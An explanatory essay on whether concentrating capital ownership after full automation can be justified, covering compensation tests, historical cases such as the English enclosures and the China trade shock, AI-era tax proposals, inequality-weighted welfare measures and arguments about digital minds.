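| Number of decisions | Average gain per person | Chance of being worse off overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 50% |
| 100 | $50 | 18% |
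| 1,000 | $500 | 0.2% |

Paying compensation a thousand times would be slow and expensive, and in this example it would hardly help anyone. For a government that makes many small decisions about roads and product standards, Hicks's argument is a good one.

But this argument requires each person's luck to change from one decision to the next. If half the population wins 40 percent of the time and the other half wins 60 percent, then after 1,000 decisions the unluckier half has lost $600 each on average and the luckier half has gained $1,600. More decisions widen the gap. Such a split could easily arise if governments follow willingness to pay, which rises with wealth.

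The decisions must also be roughly similar in size. Someone who loses $50,000 from one decision would need 100,000 others with an average gain of 50 cents to recover. Without compensation, the small owners lose all their income, and they have no reason to expect an equally large gain later.

DeMartino's main objection is that money can't repair every loss. Economists usually assume that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. He thinks this may not hold for some things people care about. For example, cheap cloth may not compensate villagers for a dam that floods their village, however much cloth they get. In an automated economy, someone might feel the same about depending for food and shelter on a few people who owe them nothing. Payments could in principle replace the income that small owners lose, but perhaps not their independence.

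### Did the losers agree in advance?

Glick and Lozada explain why legal scholars were especially eager to find a defence of the test. American federal courts hear only real disputes, in which somebody has suffered or faces an injury. They argue that every case therefore has a winner and a loser, so a standard under which nobody may lose cannot help decide it.

Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law Adjudication*, argued that the losers have often consented. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and doesn't win has no complaint, because she accepted the risk. Similarly, people who own land near a factory lose money if it moves to another town, but they paid less for the land if everyone knew the factory might move. DeMartino finds a blunter version in Hicks, who described the "hard-boiled attitude" that losers deserve no compensation because they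 should have allowed for the risk.

Posner's argument works best for rules about car accidents. Under strict liability, a driver who injures someone pays even if she was careful, while under negligence she pays only if she was careless. Suppose insurance against both causing and suffering accidents costs each driver $1,000 a year under strict liability and $950 under negligence, because the negligence rule leads to fewer claims. A woman hit by a careful driver can't sue under the negligence rule, but her own insurance covers her and she has saved $50 every year, so before the accident she had good reason to prefer that rule.

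Coleman replied that being compensated for a loss isn't the same as consenting to it. If a stranger takes your bicycle and leaves its full price in cash, you've been compensated, but you didn't agree to the sale. In 1973, Dworkin had made a related point about John Rawls's theory of justice, arguing that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. These objections show that Posner can't call the accident rule consensual in the ordinary sense. They matter less in the case of the woman with cheap insurance, because she got an actual benefit in exchange for the risk.

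The small owners would get nothing comparable. If a company's shares might lose value for everyone who holds them, they sell for less, which compensates buyers for the risk. But if the government might confiscate shares only from small owners, large owners will still pay close to full price. Small owners have to match that price to buy any shares, so they bear the risk without a discount.

The argument also depends on what people know when they supposedly consent. Suppose there are 300 small owners with one unit of capital each and seven large owners with 100 units each. Someone who didn't know which of the 307 people she would be would have an expected income of about 0.186 before the transfer and 0.195 after it, a rise of 5 percent. If she cared only about expected wealth, she would accept. But she would have about a 98 percent chance of ending up with no income, which most people would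 consider a very good reason to refuse. If everyone knows which owner they are, the 300 small owners have no reason to agree.

Posner rejected asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own abilities. He objected, in a passage Hammond quotes, that this "opens the door to the claims of the nonproductive". He also accepted that under wealth maximization, people who can't earn a decent living have no say in how society uses its resources, unless someone with wealth cares about them. He admitted that this "grates on modern sensibilities" but thought no major ethical system could avoid it. Hammond found the conclusion unacceptable and thought utilitarianism did avoid it.

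When Posner wrote, most adults could earn a living, so the people he counted as unproductive were a minority. After full automation, they would include nearly everyone who owns no capital. His argument from consent would then fail for most people, because they know that they would lose and he doesn't allow them to reason as though they might have been someone else.

### Hanson and Caplan on making deals

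The economist Robin Hanson defends efficiency differently. In his Overcoming Bias post *Efficient Isn't Moral*, he describes it as a tool for finding deals that tend to get everyone more of what they want. He doesn't expect such deals to be moral unless people want to be moral. If some people find an outcome offensive, their wish to avoid it counts like any other want, and if strong enough, it can change which deals are available. On this view, an economist helps people reach an agreement without deciding who deserves what.

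Caplan (2010), an economist and blogger, replied that efficiency can equally well be used to hurt the people who don't want the efficient outcome. Hanson answered that gains and losses tend to cancel out, but Caplan thought this only reduced the number of losers. In an earlier Econlib post (2009), Caplan had named Kim Jong-Il, then dictator of North Korea, as someone who might lose, because no sum of money could buy his way of life. An elderly misanthrope without children might also lose, because he would die before the long-run benefits reached him. Caplan guessed that at least 10 percent of people would lose if governments always chose the efficient policy.

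In the comments, Hanson suggested asking instead how many people could reasonably expect to lose if they decided at about age ten. He put the number below 1 percent, provided that governments "compensated for a few simple and obvious factors". Both figures are guesses, but Hanson's depends on that compensation. In an automated economy, whether a ten-year-old's parents own capital would be one of the most obvious factors in her prospects, and compensating for it would mean paying the small owners.

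Hanson's view of efficiency as a way to find deals gives even less support to an unpaid transfer. The small owners would lose everything, so they wouldn't agree. A mediator would suggest that they keep their claims and let the large owners manage the capital, or that the large owners buy it from them for at least 15 a year. Hanson also wrote in the comments that if a reform would help 90 percent of people but needed more than 90 percent agreement, he would sadly set it aside as infeasible. His approach therefore supports the transfer only if the small owners are paid.

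### Can taxes fix the distribution later?

Many legal scholars think courts should choose rules that pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, and legislatures should deal with distribution through taxes and payments. Duncan Kennedy, a critic of this mainstream view, describes it in *Law and Economics from the Perspective of CLS*. CLS stands for critical legal studies, a movement that treats legal rules as political choices.

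In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the main argument for redistributing through income taxes rather than legal rules. Suppose courts ordered rich drivers to pay higher damages than poor drivers for the same accident. A surgeon would know that earning more could increase the damages she owes, so the rule would discourage her from working, much as an income tax does. It would also lead her to spend too much effort avoiding accidents. An income tax could take the same amount from her without affecting how she drives. Everyone could therefore be better off if courts ignored her income and the legislature taxed it.

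Choi lists several replies. Christine Jolls argues that people may respond less to a redistributive legal rule than to a tax, in which case the rule does less damage. Chris Sanchirico argues that taxes on earnings are an imperfect way to redistribute according to people's abilities, and that legal rules can sometimes help. Zachary Liscow's more practical reply is that people form opinions about each policy separately, so a legislature won't raise taxes on the rich just because a court has chosen an efficient rule that favours them.

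Kaplow and Shavell's argument is persuasive for accident law, but it doesn't easily apply to the ownership of machines. In the surgeon's case, both policies discourage work, and the special damages do additional harm. Letting small owners keep their capital doesn't require a tax, but it costs the economy 3 a year because they earn lower returns. Taking their capital and then taxing the large owners avoids that cost but discourages the large owners from saving, which could cost the economy more than 3 a year.

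The division between courts and legislatures also makes less sense when ownership produces nearly all income. A legislature can adjust for the limited effect that a rule about accidents has on who is rich, but a rule about who owns the machines would itself determine most of the distribution. Kennedy's point that the basic rules of private law have large effects on distribution would then apply far more strongly than today.

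Liscow's objection is partly weaker here, because a transfer of most of the world's capital would be hard to overlook, and the legislature might well promise payments at the same time. But the large owners would receive the capital once, while the small owners would need payments every year. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that a legislature would end the payments for good, the payments would have about even odds of lasting 35 years. The small owners could vote to defend them, but they would have no income to campaign with and no labour to withhold, and their opponents would control the machines.

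### One large change

DeMartino's example is the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, particularly in formerly communist countries. Many economists supported changing prices, trade and ownership quickly and all at once, an approach they called shock therapy. DeMartino reports that in 1989 the economist Jeffrey Sachs advised Polish legislators to work out how much society could take and then move three times faster, and told them the crisis would be over in six months. According to DeMartino, the advocates wanted speed partly so that the people likely to lose wouldn't have time to organize.

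DeMartino assumes the harm from these reforms rather than measuring it, and he doesn't deny that they had benefits. Poland's economy started growing again in 1992 and kept growing for more than 25 years, so the example doesn't show that fast reform is a mistake. But Hicks's argument is little comfort to a Polish worker who lost his job, his savings and his cheap housing all within a few years. And if reformers move quickly to prevent losers from organizing, they weaken the people who would have to demand compensation later.

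A government could try to avoid these problems by moving capital one unit at a time. Each of the 300 steps would give the large owners 0.06 a year and cost one small owner 0.05, the same six-to-five ratio as in the coin-toss example. This would create the many small decisions that Hicks's argument requires, but the large owners would gain from all 300 of them, and each small owner would lose once and never gain.

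## Have losers been paid before, and could they be paid after full automation?

Governments have sometimes compensated people who lost from a large economic change, but rarely in full. The English parliamentary enclosures put farmland under fewer, more independent managers and raised harvests, so they are a close precedent for moving machines to their most productive owners. More recently, many Americans lost their jobs to Chinese imports, even though the United States had a programme specifically for workers displaced by trade.

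### The English enclosures

In parts of England in 1750, a farmer's land still lay in narrow strips scattered across three large open fields. Villagers also had common rights over land they didn't own, which let them graze animals on the fields after harvest, cut turf for fuel and dig clay for building. Enclosure replaced the strips with compact private farms and ended these rights.

Enclosing a whole parish once required every landowner to agree. From about 1750, Parliament would usually approve a plan if the owners of three quarters of the land by value supported it. This replaced something like the Pareto standard with a vote weighted by wealth. In the example of the 1,000 units of capital, the large owners hold 70 percent, so they would need the support of a few small owners under the three-quarters rule but could go ahead alone under the two-thirds rule that Parliament adopted in 1836.

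*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) compares 1,163 parishes that Parliament had enclosed with about 2,500 that it hadn't. Parishes with the most to gain were more likely to apply for enclosure, which would bias a simple comparison. But committees made up mostly of local members of Parliament judged the applications, and some committees were stricter than others. The paper therefore uses the success rate of applications from the 350 nearest parishes to predict whether a parish would be enclosed. It finds that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent and raised the Gini coefficient for land by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74.

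The 45 percent applies to parishes whose decision depended on their chances in Parliament. For the average parish, Heldring and colleagues estimate that the effect is 75 to 78 percent smaller, or about 10 percent. The main estimate also shrinks towards zero if they exclude more than roughly the nearest 100 parishes from the success rate. Earlier historians' estimates range from almost no gain to about 25 percent. Enclosure probably raised output, but nobody knows by how much.

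Some of the losers were paid. Commissioners, usually three to a parish, heard claims and divided the land. Owners exchanged their strips for compact plots, and people entitled to a tenth of the harvest often received land instead. But rights to use the commons were often informal and hard to prove, and the commissioners did not compensate all of them.

Even people who received land could end up worse off, because they had to help pay for the survey, the commissioners, and new roads and fences. These cost at least £12 an acre on average. A farmer with 20 acres could owe £240, almost five times his yearly income, due at the time of enclosure. A brief from the Cato Institute (2023) reports that the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in unenclosed ones.

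Most historians now think the enclosure commissioners followed the law carefully, although Karl Marx called enclosure a form of robbery. *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001) found that in ten Midlands settlements most labourers had no common rights to lose. Enclosure compensated people for property they could prove they owned. By that standard, a worker who loses her wages to a machine and owns no capital would be owed nothing, because a wage isn't property.

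### Chinese imports and American workers

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. They measured how much Chinese imports grew in the industries that each area specialized in. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, yearly wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Social Security and welfare income rose by about $17, or 3 percent of the loss.

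Government records that also include medical care and unemployment benefits show a larger increase, of $58 per resident. Only 23 cents of this came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. For many people, the main help available was disability insurance, which paid them for leaving the workforce. It contributed about $8 of the increase, and roughly one in ten people who lost work went on to receive it.

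Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962. Workers had to petition as a group and then claim their benefits through state agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The fact sheet *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) reports that the programme has served more than 5 million people since 1974 but had only 6,886 participants in the 2023 fiscal year. A termination clause in the law took effect on 1 July 2022, and the U.S. Department of Labor says it has been unable to certify new workers since then.

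The losses lasted much longer than the surge in imports. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that China's gains in the American market levelled off around 2010, but incomes in exposed areas were still lower in 2019. From 2000 to 2019, income per person grew 1.8 percentage points less in an area with high exposure than in one with low exposure. They describe Trade Adjustment Assistance as "far too small" to have reached most workers who lost their jobs.

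The country as a whole probably gained. Two economic models put the average gain at about 0.2 percent of income, which would mean that areas with roughly a third of the population still lost overall. If cheaper goods were worth 1.25 percent of income, as another estimate implies, areas with about 6 percent of the population lost overall.

Many places eventually recovered, but often without the workers who had lost their jobs. Autor, Dorn and colleagues followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 in *Places versus people* (2025). After 2010, exposed areas gained more jobs than they had lost, mostly in services such as shops, restaurants and schools. Many of these jobs went to people entering work for the first time. Workers who had been in manufacturing when the imports arrived did not recover on average. This is evidence against relying on Hicks's hope that gains and losses will even out,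 at least for one large change within a working life.

### The cost of paying

Hicks warned that paying compensation can itself reduce output. Autor and colleagues use a typical estimate that each dollar of tax costs the economy another 40 cents. At that rate, paying $58 to each resident of an exposed area costs the economy about another $23 per resident.

The same rate would matter a great deal for the transfer of capital, in which the large owners' income rises from 42 to 60 before they pay the small owners 15.

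| Extra cost of each dollar paid | Small owners' income | Lost output | Large owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| 20 cents | 15 | 3 | 42 |
| 40 cents | 15 | 6 | 39 |

At 40 cents, the large owners would be worse off than before the transfer. For both groups to gain, concentration would have to raise output from 57 to more than 63. But economists estimated the 40 cents for an economy where taxes do much of their damage by discouraging work, and full automation would change that.

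### Would full automation make payment easier?

A much larger economy could replace everyone's wages with a small part of its output. If wages make up 70 percent of income today, the same sum would be 35 percent of the total after output doubles and 7 percent after it rises tenfold. Paying people that sum would keep their incomes at the old level, although they would fall far behind the owners of machines.

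Payments that discourage work would also do less harm, because the economy wouldn't need people to work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that discouraging work matters less as labour's share of income shrinks. They also cite a result that governments should make payments conditional on work only if working has benefits that people overlook, such as social connections or daily structure.

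Deciding whom to pay would also be easier. Trade Adjustment Assistance required proof that imports had caused each group's job losses. If machines replace almost everyone, an equal payment to all citizens would reach the losers without anyone having to prove that automation took their jobs.

But taxing capital could be harder than taxing workers, because investors can build their machines in another country. Suppose they can earn 6 percent anywhere, and one country takes 3 percentage points of that in tax. In a textbook economy, investors build less there until the remaining machines are scarce enough to earn 9 percent before tax. In an AK economy, scarcity doesn't raise the return, so investors would have no reason to build another machine in that country. The government could still tax existing data centres, which are hard to move, but that would discourage investors from building more.

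Some countries may have few machine owners to tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers a country whose machines belong largely to foreigners. It points out that inequality within the country is the same whether the income goes to foreign owners or to autonomous AI systems, because the country's citizens don't receive it in either case.

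Even a worldwide tax would slow growth if it reduced saving, and the damage would be greater once machines can build more machines. People living on the payments would also have little bargaining power. Displaced American workers could still vote, and most could still work, yet the programme created for them stopped accepting new people.

### Paying displaced workers before full automation

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study the period when people still build AI. Their model has three groups of workers. AI can replace the first group, which includes some coders and customer-service staff. The second group, which includes machine-learning engineers, helps build AI. The third group, which includes doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

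As AI improves, wages fall for the workers it displaces, rise faster than total output for the people who build it, and rise in line with output for a third group. Because output grows, a government can tax the people who build AI, pay the displaced workers and leave all three groups better off than before.

How the tax changes over time depends on what the government wants to achieve. If it only wants to keep displaced workers at their old level of consumption, the rate first rises and then falls. In an invented example, displaced workers need 5 when the builders earn 100, then 40 when the builders earn 200, and then 60 when the builders earn 1,000, so the tax rate goes from 5 percent to 20 percent and then down to 6 percent. But if the government wants displaced workers to gain as much as everyone else, the rate has to keep rising, because the gap in wages keeps growing.

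If one company has a monopoly on AI, taxing its profits won't initially raise enough to compensate displaced workers, because their losses at first grow faster than the profits. The government also has to tax the people who build AI until the profits are large enough on their own.

Jackson and Kanik assume that everyone works the same amount whatever the tax, so taxing wages causes no loss of efficiency in their model. They also assume that AI always needs human builders. Under full automation, the builders' wages would disappear, and the government would have to tax the owners of the machines instead.

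### Taxing what people consume

Korinek and Lockwood model what happens as wages shrink. People differ in how much they can earn and how much capital they start with. The government sets flat taxes that never change and pays everyone the same amount. They conclude that, while people are still the main consumers, a tax on consumption should raise most of the money.

Their reason is that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages together with a one-time tax on the capital people already own. Without wages, only the one-time tax is left. If the consumption tax rate is t:

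equivalent one-time tax on capital = t ÷ (1 + t)

A 25 percent consumption tax is therefore like taking 20 percent of everyone's starting capital. An owner can't reduce the tax by saving less, so a flat consumption tax doesn't distort saving. Korinek and Lockwood note that the two policies match exactly only if the government also saves some of what it collects at the start.

Suppose the large owners receive all 60 a year after the transfer. If everyone spends their whole income and taxes don't affect output, a consumption tax of about 34 percent, with the revenue shared equally among all 307 people, would give the small owners 15 a year between them and leave the large owners with 45. Both groups would be at least as well off as before the transfer.

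But if the large owners invest half of the 60, the rate has to be about 105 percent to raise the same 15 for the small owners. The large owners would pay more tax later, when they spent their savings, but the small owners need money for food now. An owner who wants influence rather than luxuries might keep investing all his life and pay very little tax. And if owners expect the rate to rise, they have a reason to spend sooner and invest less, so the government has to convince them that the rate won't rise.

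### Taxing machines

A consumption tax also fails if AI systems use most of what the economy produces for their own purposes. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly. They compare deciding how much to tax to harvesting a resource that grows, because taking more now leaves less to take later.

In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. Suppose AI systems have $100 trillion in capital, which would grow 10 percent a year without a tax. A 4 percent tax brings in $4 trillion in the first year, and the capital still grows 6 percent. An 8 percent tax brings in $8 trillion but leaves growth of only 2 percent. After about 18 years, the lower tax brings in more each year.

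The 4 percent tax applies to the value of the capital, not to the income from it, so if the capital earns 6 percent, the tax takes two thirds of its income. The model also assumes that people can still make autonomous AI systems pay the tax, which might be the hardest part.

While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing the robots and computing power that businesses use, because that would discourage firms from building more of them. They make an exception for rents, which are returns beyond what it takes to persuade someone to invest. Income from land or a unique collection of data can be a rent, which a government can tax heavily without reducing investment.

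If large owners earn 6 percent only because they have access to the best private firms, and would have invested for 5, the extra percentage point is a rent. Taxing it would do no harm, but moving more capital to these owners wouldn't raise output either. If they earn more because investing on a large scale is cheaper, concentration does raise output, but a tax on their returns is more likely to slow output growth. So taxing large owners to pay losers does the least harm when the argument for concentration is weakest. In practice, these two reasons for higher returns are hard to tell apart.

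Growiec and colleagues put more emphasis on capital taxes. In their framework, production needs both physical capital and instructions, which can come from people or from AI. Once AI can provide all the instructions, physical capital becomes the scarce input, because AI is easy to copy but every copy needs chips or robots to run on. Physical capital's share of income then approaches 100 percent.

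They conclude that only policies that share the ownership of this capital, or the income from it, can permanently reduce inequality. Examples include giving everyone capital of their own and paying a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. The link to capital income matters because a fixed payment that starts at a fifth of average income would be worth only about 2 percent of average income after 24 years if the economy grew by 10 percent a year.

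The two papers conflict less than their recommendations suggest, because they address different questions. Korinek and Lockwood ask which tax raises money with the least damage to investment. Growiec and colleagues ask which policies reduce inequality, and they deliberately leave people's preferences and market details out of their framework. They assume that owners will keep saving enough for the economy to grow, so their results can't show how much a capital tax would slow growth. They also assume that AI systems do what people want.

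### A promise and a payment

All of these models show that the winners could pay, but not that they will, or that they will keep paying once they no longer need anyone's consent. Korinek and Lockwood mention windfall clauses, in which AI companies voluntarily commit to share exceptionally large profits. A company could make such a promise sincerely and still find reasons to reinterpret it once the profits arrive. A law is firmer, but it doesn't guarantee compensation either, as Trade Adjustment Assistance shows.

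Promised payments are worth less from the start if they might later stop. The small owners' capital earns 5 percent, so a safe income of 15 a year is worth 300 to them. With the 2 percent yearly chance of cancellation from the earlier example, the large owners would have to promise about 21 a year to match that value. But they gain only 18 a year from the transfer, so they could come out ahead only if the payments eventually stopped.

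The large owners could avoid this problem by paying at the start. At a return of 6 percent, claims on 250 units of capital yield 15 a year. If the large owners gave the small owners those claims, they could keep managing all 1,000 units themselves and would have 45 a year, 3 more than before. But the small owners would then own a quarter of the economy's capital, nearly as much as under pooling, where they keep their claims on all 300 units. So compensation that the winners can't easily withdraw requires leaving the small owners with most of their capital.

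Even ownership isn't completely safe. English smallholders received land that was legally theirs, and some had to sell it to pay for the fences. A government could prevent this by covering the costs itself or by restricting sales. Protecting people from a change in the law is harder. Parliament abolished villagers' rights to the commons even though those rights were centuries old.

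## Can more output make up for a more unequal division?

Even if the winners never compensate the losers, someone could defend concentrated ownership by arguing that a larger total is worth a less equal division. That argument needs a social welfare function, which specifies how much a rich person's gain counts against a poor person's loss.

### Putting the trade-off in one number

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a way to convert any division of income into the equal income that would be just as good. Aaberge et al. (2017) credit his paper with transforming how economists measure inequality, although Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969. The formula is:

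equal equivalent income = (average of y^(1 − η))^(1 ÷ (1 − η))

Here y is each person's income and η (eta) measures aversion to inequality. If η is 0, the formula gives average income, so only the total counts. If η is 1, an extra unit of income counts twice as much for someone with half the income, and if η is 2, four times as much. When η is 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so economists use the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their incomes.

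*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that Atkinson drew on research about risk. A cautious person facing a lottery over incomes could use the same formula to find the certain income she would accept instead.

Suppose everyone starts with an income of 100. Ownership then becomes more concentrated and average income doubles to 200, but 90 percent of people now have 90 and the other 10 percent have 1,190.

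| η | Value of a unit to someone with 90, compared with someone with 1,190 | Equal equivalent income | Its limit if only the top tenth's income keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 200 | none |
| 1 | 13 times as much | 116.5 | none |
| 1.3 | 29 times as much | 108 | 128 |
| 2 | 175 times as much | 99 | 100 |

The equal equivalent income was 100 before the change, whatever the value of η, so the change is an improvement if η is below about 1.9 and a loss if it is higher. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* expresses the gap between average and equal equivalent income as a share of the average. At an η of 1 this share is 42 percent, so people could give up that share of their total income and be just as well off overall if they split the rest equally.

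The last column matters most for an economy that might grow a thousandfold. With an η of 2, no gain for the top tenth could make up for the others' loss of 10. With an η of 1, a large enough gain could, but multiplying the top tenth's income by 1,000 would only about double the equal equivalent income.

The unpaid transfer of 300 units of capital does much worse. The income of each of the 300 small owners falls from 0.05 a year to zero, and that of each of the seven large owners rises from 6 to about 8.6. The transfer is an improvement only if η is below about 0.03. A large owner starts out 120 times as rich as a small one, so even a slight aversion to inequality outweighs an extra 3 units of output. When η is 1 or more, the equal equivalent income falls to zero if anyone has no income.

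Choosing η involves both evidence and ethics. Economists can study how quickly extra income stops improving people's lives. But someone who thinks helping badly off people matters more, even when they would benefit no more than others, will choose a higher η than the evidence alone supports.

### Weights that governments use

British officials make a similar judgement with distributional weights, which count a unit of income for more when it goes to a poorer person. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the finance ministry's guidance on assessing public projects, gives this formula:

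weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children they support. A pound then counts as about £2.46 if it goes to a group with half the median income, and as about 41 pence if it goes to a group with twice the median. Analysts who weight their results this way also have to present the unweighted results.

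The Department for Transport's *Distributional weight analysis review* traces the exponent of 1.3 to research by Richard Layard and colleagues in 2008. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but assumes 1.0 when comparing people today with richer people in the future. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, recommend 1.25 for both distributional weights and discounting, and consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. At every value in that range, the change in the worked example, in which most people lose a tenth of their income and the total doubles, counts as an improvement, while the unpaid transfer does not.

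The United States tried weights only briefly. On 9 November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies assess regulations, revised its main guidance, Circular A-4, to let agencies use a similar formula with an exponent of 1.4. If the median household has $75,000 a year, a dollar counts as about $4.70 for a household with $25,000 and under 3 cents for one with $1 million. The circular exempted the value of preventing deaths from weighting, and this is usually the largest benefit of federal regulations.

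According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new guidance applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. The White House's executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, required the Office of Management and Budget to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which the office did in February. The office's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) then withdrew the companion guidance, which used the same weights for federal programmes.

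Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis had opposed the American weights. One objection is that weights can favour wasteful ways of helping people. If a household with an income of $25,000 a year owns a $25,000 house, the formula values the house at about $116,000, so an agency might spend $100,000 to protect it from floods. The owner would rather have $70,000 in cash, which would also save taxpayers $30,000. This objection is good if the government would actually give the owner the cash, but if the alternative to flood protection is nothing, the owner may reasonably prefer the expensive project.

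*Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) defends the method. Its author worked on the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register. With weights, each dollar counted in the analysis represents the same amount of welfare, whoever receives it.

Both governments designed their weights for policies that leave most incomes roughly unchanged. A large transfer of capital would change the weights. In the worked example, everyone starts at the median and so has a weight of 1. For every 100 people, 90 lose a total of 900 and ten gain a total of 10,900, so the change passes easily. But if an analyst applies the British formula to incomes after the change, the gains count for only about 380 and the change fails. Atkinson's formula with the same exponent doesn't require a choice between old and new weights, and under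 it the change passes by a modest margin. Freeman and Groom similarly advise the Treasury to calculate welfare explicitly for the largest projects instead of relying on standard discount rates.

### Weights from the cost of redistribution

In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Hendren (2020) calculates weights from what it costs the government to make someone at each income level $1 better off through the tax system. He does this without deciding how much more a poor person's gain should matter.

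Giving someone another $1 through the tax system can cost the government more or less than $1, because taxes affect how much people earn. Using American tax returns from 2012, Hendren estimates that giving low earners another $1 through tax credits costs about $1.15, because some people change how much they earn to get a larger credit. A tax cut worth $1 to high earners costs only about $0.65, because they earn more when their tax rate falls and pay tax on the extra earnings.

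If a new policy makes a poor person $1 better off, the government can reduce that person's tax credits by $1, save $1.15, and make rich people $1.77 better off. Taking $1 from the rich provides only about $0.57 for the poor. A $1 benefit to the poor is therefore worth more than a $1 benefit to the rich, even to someone who cares only about efficiency. Hendren calculates that average American household income rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012, but that sharing the growth equally through the tax system would have reduced the gain to about $15,000.

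With these weights, the large owners' gain of 18 counts as 11.7 and the small owners' loss of 15 counts as 17.25, so the transfer fails the test. To pass, it would need to give the large owners more than 26.5. Hendren warns that the weights are accurate only for small changes and vary between countries. They also reflect how people respond to income taxes, and those responses would matter much less under full automation.

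Even so, his method raises a problem for anyone who wants to concentrate ownership first and help the losers later. If capital taxes do a lot of damage after full automation, redistribution will be expensive and the weights will favour the small owners even more. If capital taxes do little damage, the weights will be close to 1 and the transfer may pass, but the large owners will then have little excuse for not compensating the small owners, because doing so will be cheap.

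### People who benefit more

Atkinson's formula assumes that everyone gets the same well-being from the same income. If some people are better at turning resources into well-being, someone who wants to maximize total well-being may give them more. The "productive" people are then those who gain the most well-being from what they consume. The earlier solution of separating control from claims doesn't help here, because a small owner can hire a better manager but can't use someone else's capacity for well-being.

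Francis Edgeworth made this argument in *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881. He suggested that differences in the capacity for happiness could justify better pay for talented people and privileges for men over women. His examples reflect the prejudices of his class, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. Suppose one person gets twice as much well-being as another from any given income. Dividing 100 units to maximize their total well-being gives:

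| How quickly extra income stops helping (η) | More capable person | Less capable person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 41 |
| 1 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 |

The ratio of their shares equals the ratio of their capacities raised to the power 1/η. As η approaches 0, the more capable person's share approaches the whole.

Abba Lerner replied in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that nobody knows who has the greater capacity. In the middle row of the table, moving from 50–50 to 67–33 adds 0.17 to total well-being if the larger share goes to the right person and subtracts 0.52 if it goes to the wrong one. If both are equally likely, an equal division is best. His argument holds for any number of people, as long as extra income helps each of them less and less.

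In a 1947 review of the book, Milton Friedman asked what Lerner would do if someone could measure these capacities. Suppose a hundred Americans were such efficient pleasure machines that maximizing total satisfaction required giving each of them ten thousand times as much income as anyone else. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this, and thought he must value equality for its own sake. The objection shows how much Lerner's case depends on ignorance, which better measurement might one day remove. Lerner's argument also takes total income as given, so it can't show how much output is worth giving up for equality.

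Amartya Sen objected to the aim of maximizing the total. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), he considered a disabled person who gets half as much well-being as someone else from any given income. The formula in the middle row would give the disabled person 33 units and the other person 67, leaving the disabled person worse off because of both the disability and the smaller income. Sen proposed that someone who is worse off at every level of income should get more income than the other person.

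But disability doesn't always reduce the benefit of extra resources. Cleo, who needed help to wash and dress, gained more well-being from the single robot than anyone else would have. Maximizing the total disadvantages disabled people only when money can do little to help them.

### Digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom extend Edgeworth's argument to digital minds. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than any human does. Robert Nozick imagined such a being, the "utility monster", in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom argue that super-beneficiaries could eventually exist, and that most popular theories of well-being allow for them.

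A digital mind wouldn't need a house, food or medicine, and might run on little electricity. If the energy that supports one human for a month could instead support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Designers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. A mind on faster hardware might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

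Shulman and Bostrom think that if such minds already exist, maximizing total well-being would clearly mean giving them everything and letting humanity die out once people are no longer useful. Other moral views forbid taking people's property for this purpose, but even ordinary welfare programmes could fail to support people. If quickly multiplying digital minds were entitled to the same basic income as people, the payment could fall below what a person needs to survive. If the government instead gave priority to whoever would benefit most, it might fund another year of life for a digital mind before another day for a human.

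*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper fails to distinguish minds that individually benefit enormously from minds that are merely numerous. A trillion digital minds with ordinary needs would each have an ordinary claim, and a rule of equal shares would together give them nearly everything. Someone who rejects the utility monster because no individual should count for that much may still have no argument against giving most resources to a very large population.

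Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99 percent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. For someone who wants the largest total, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving these minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think this split might also be at least 90 percent as good for humans as keeping everything, because the future economy could be astronomically larger.

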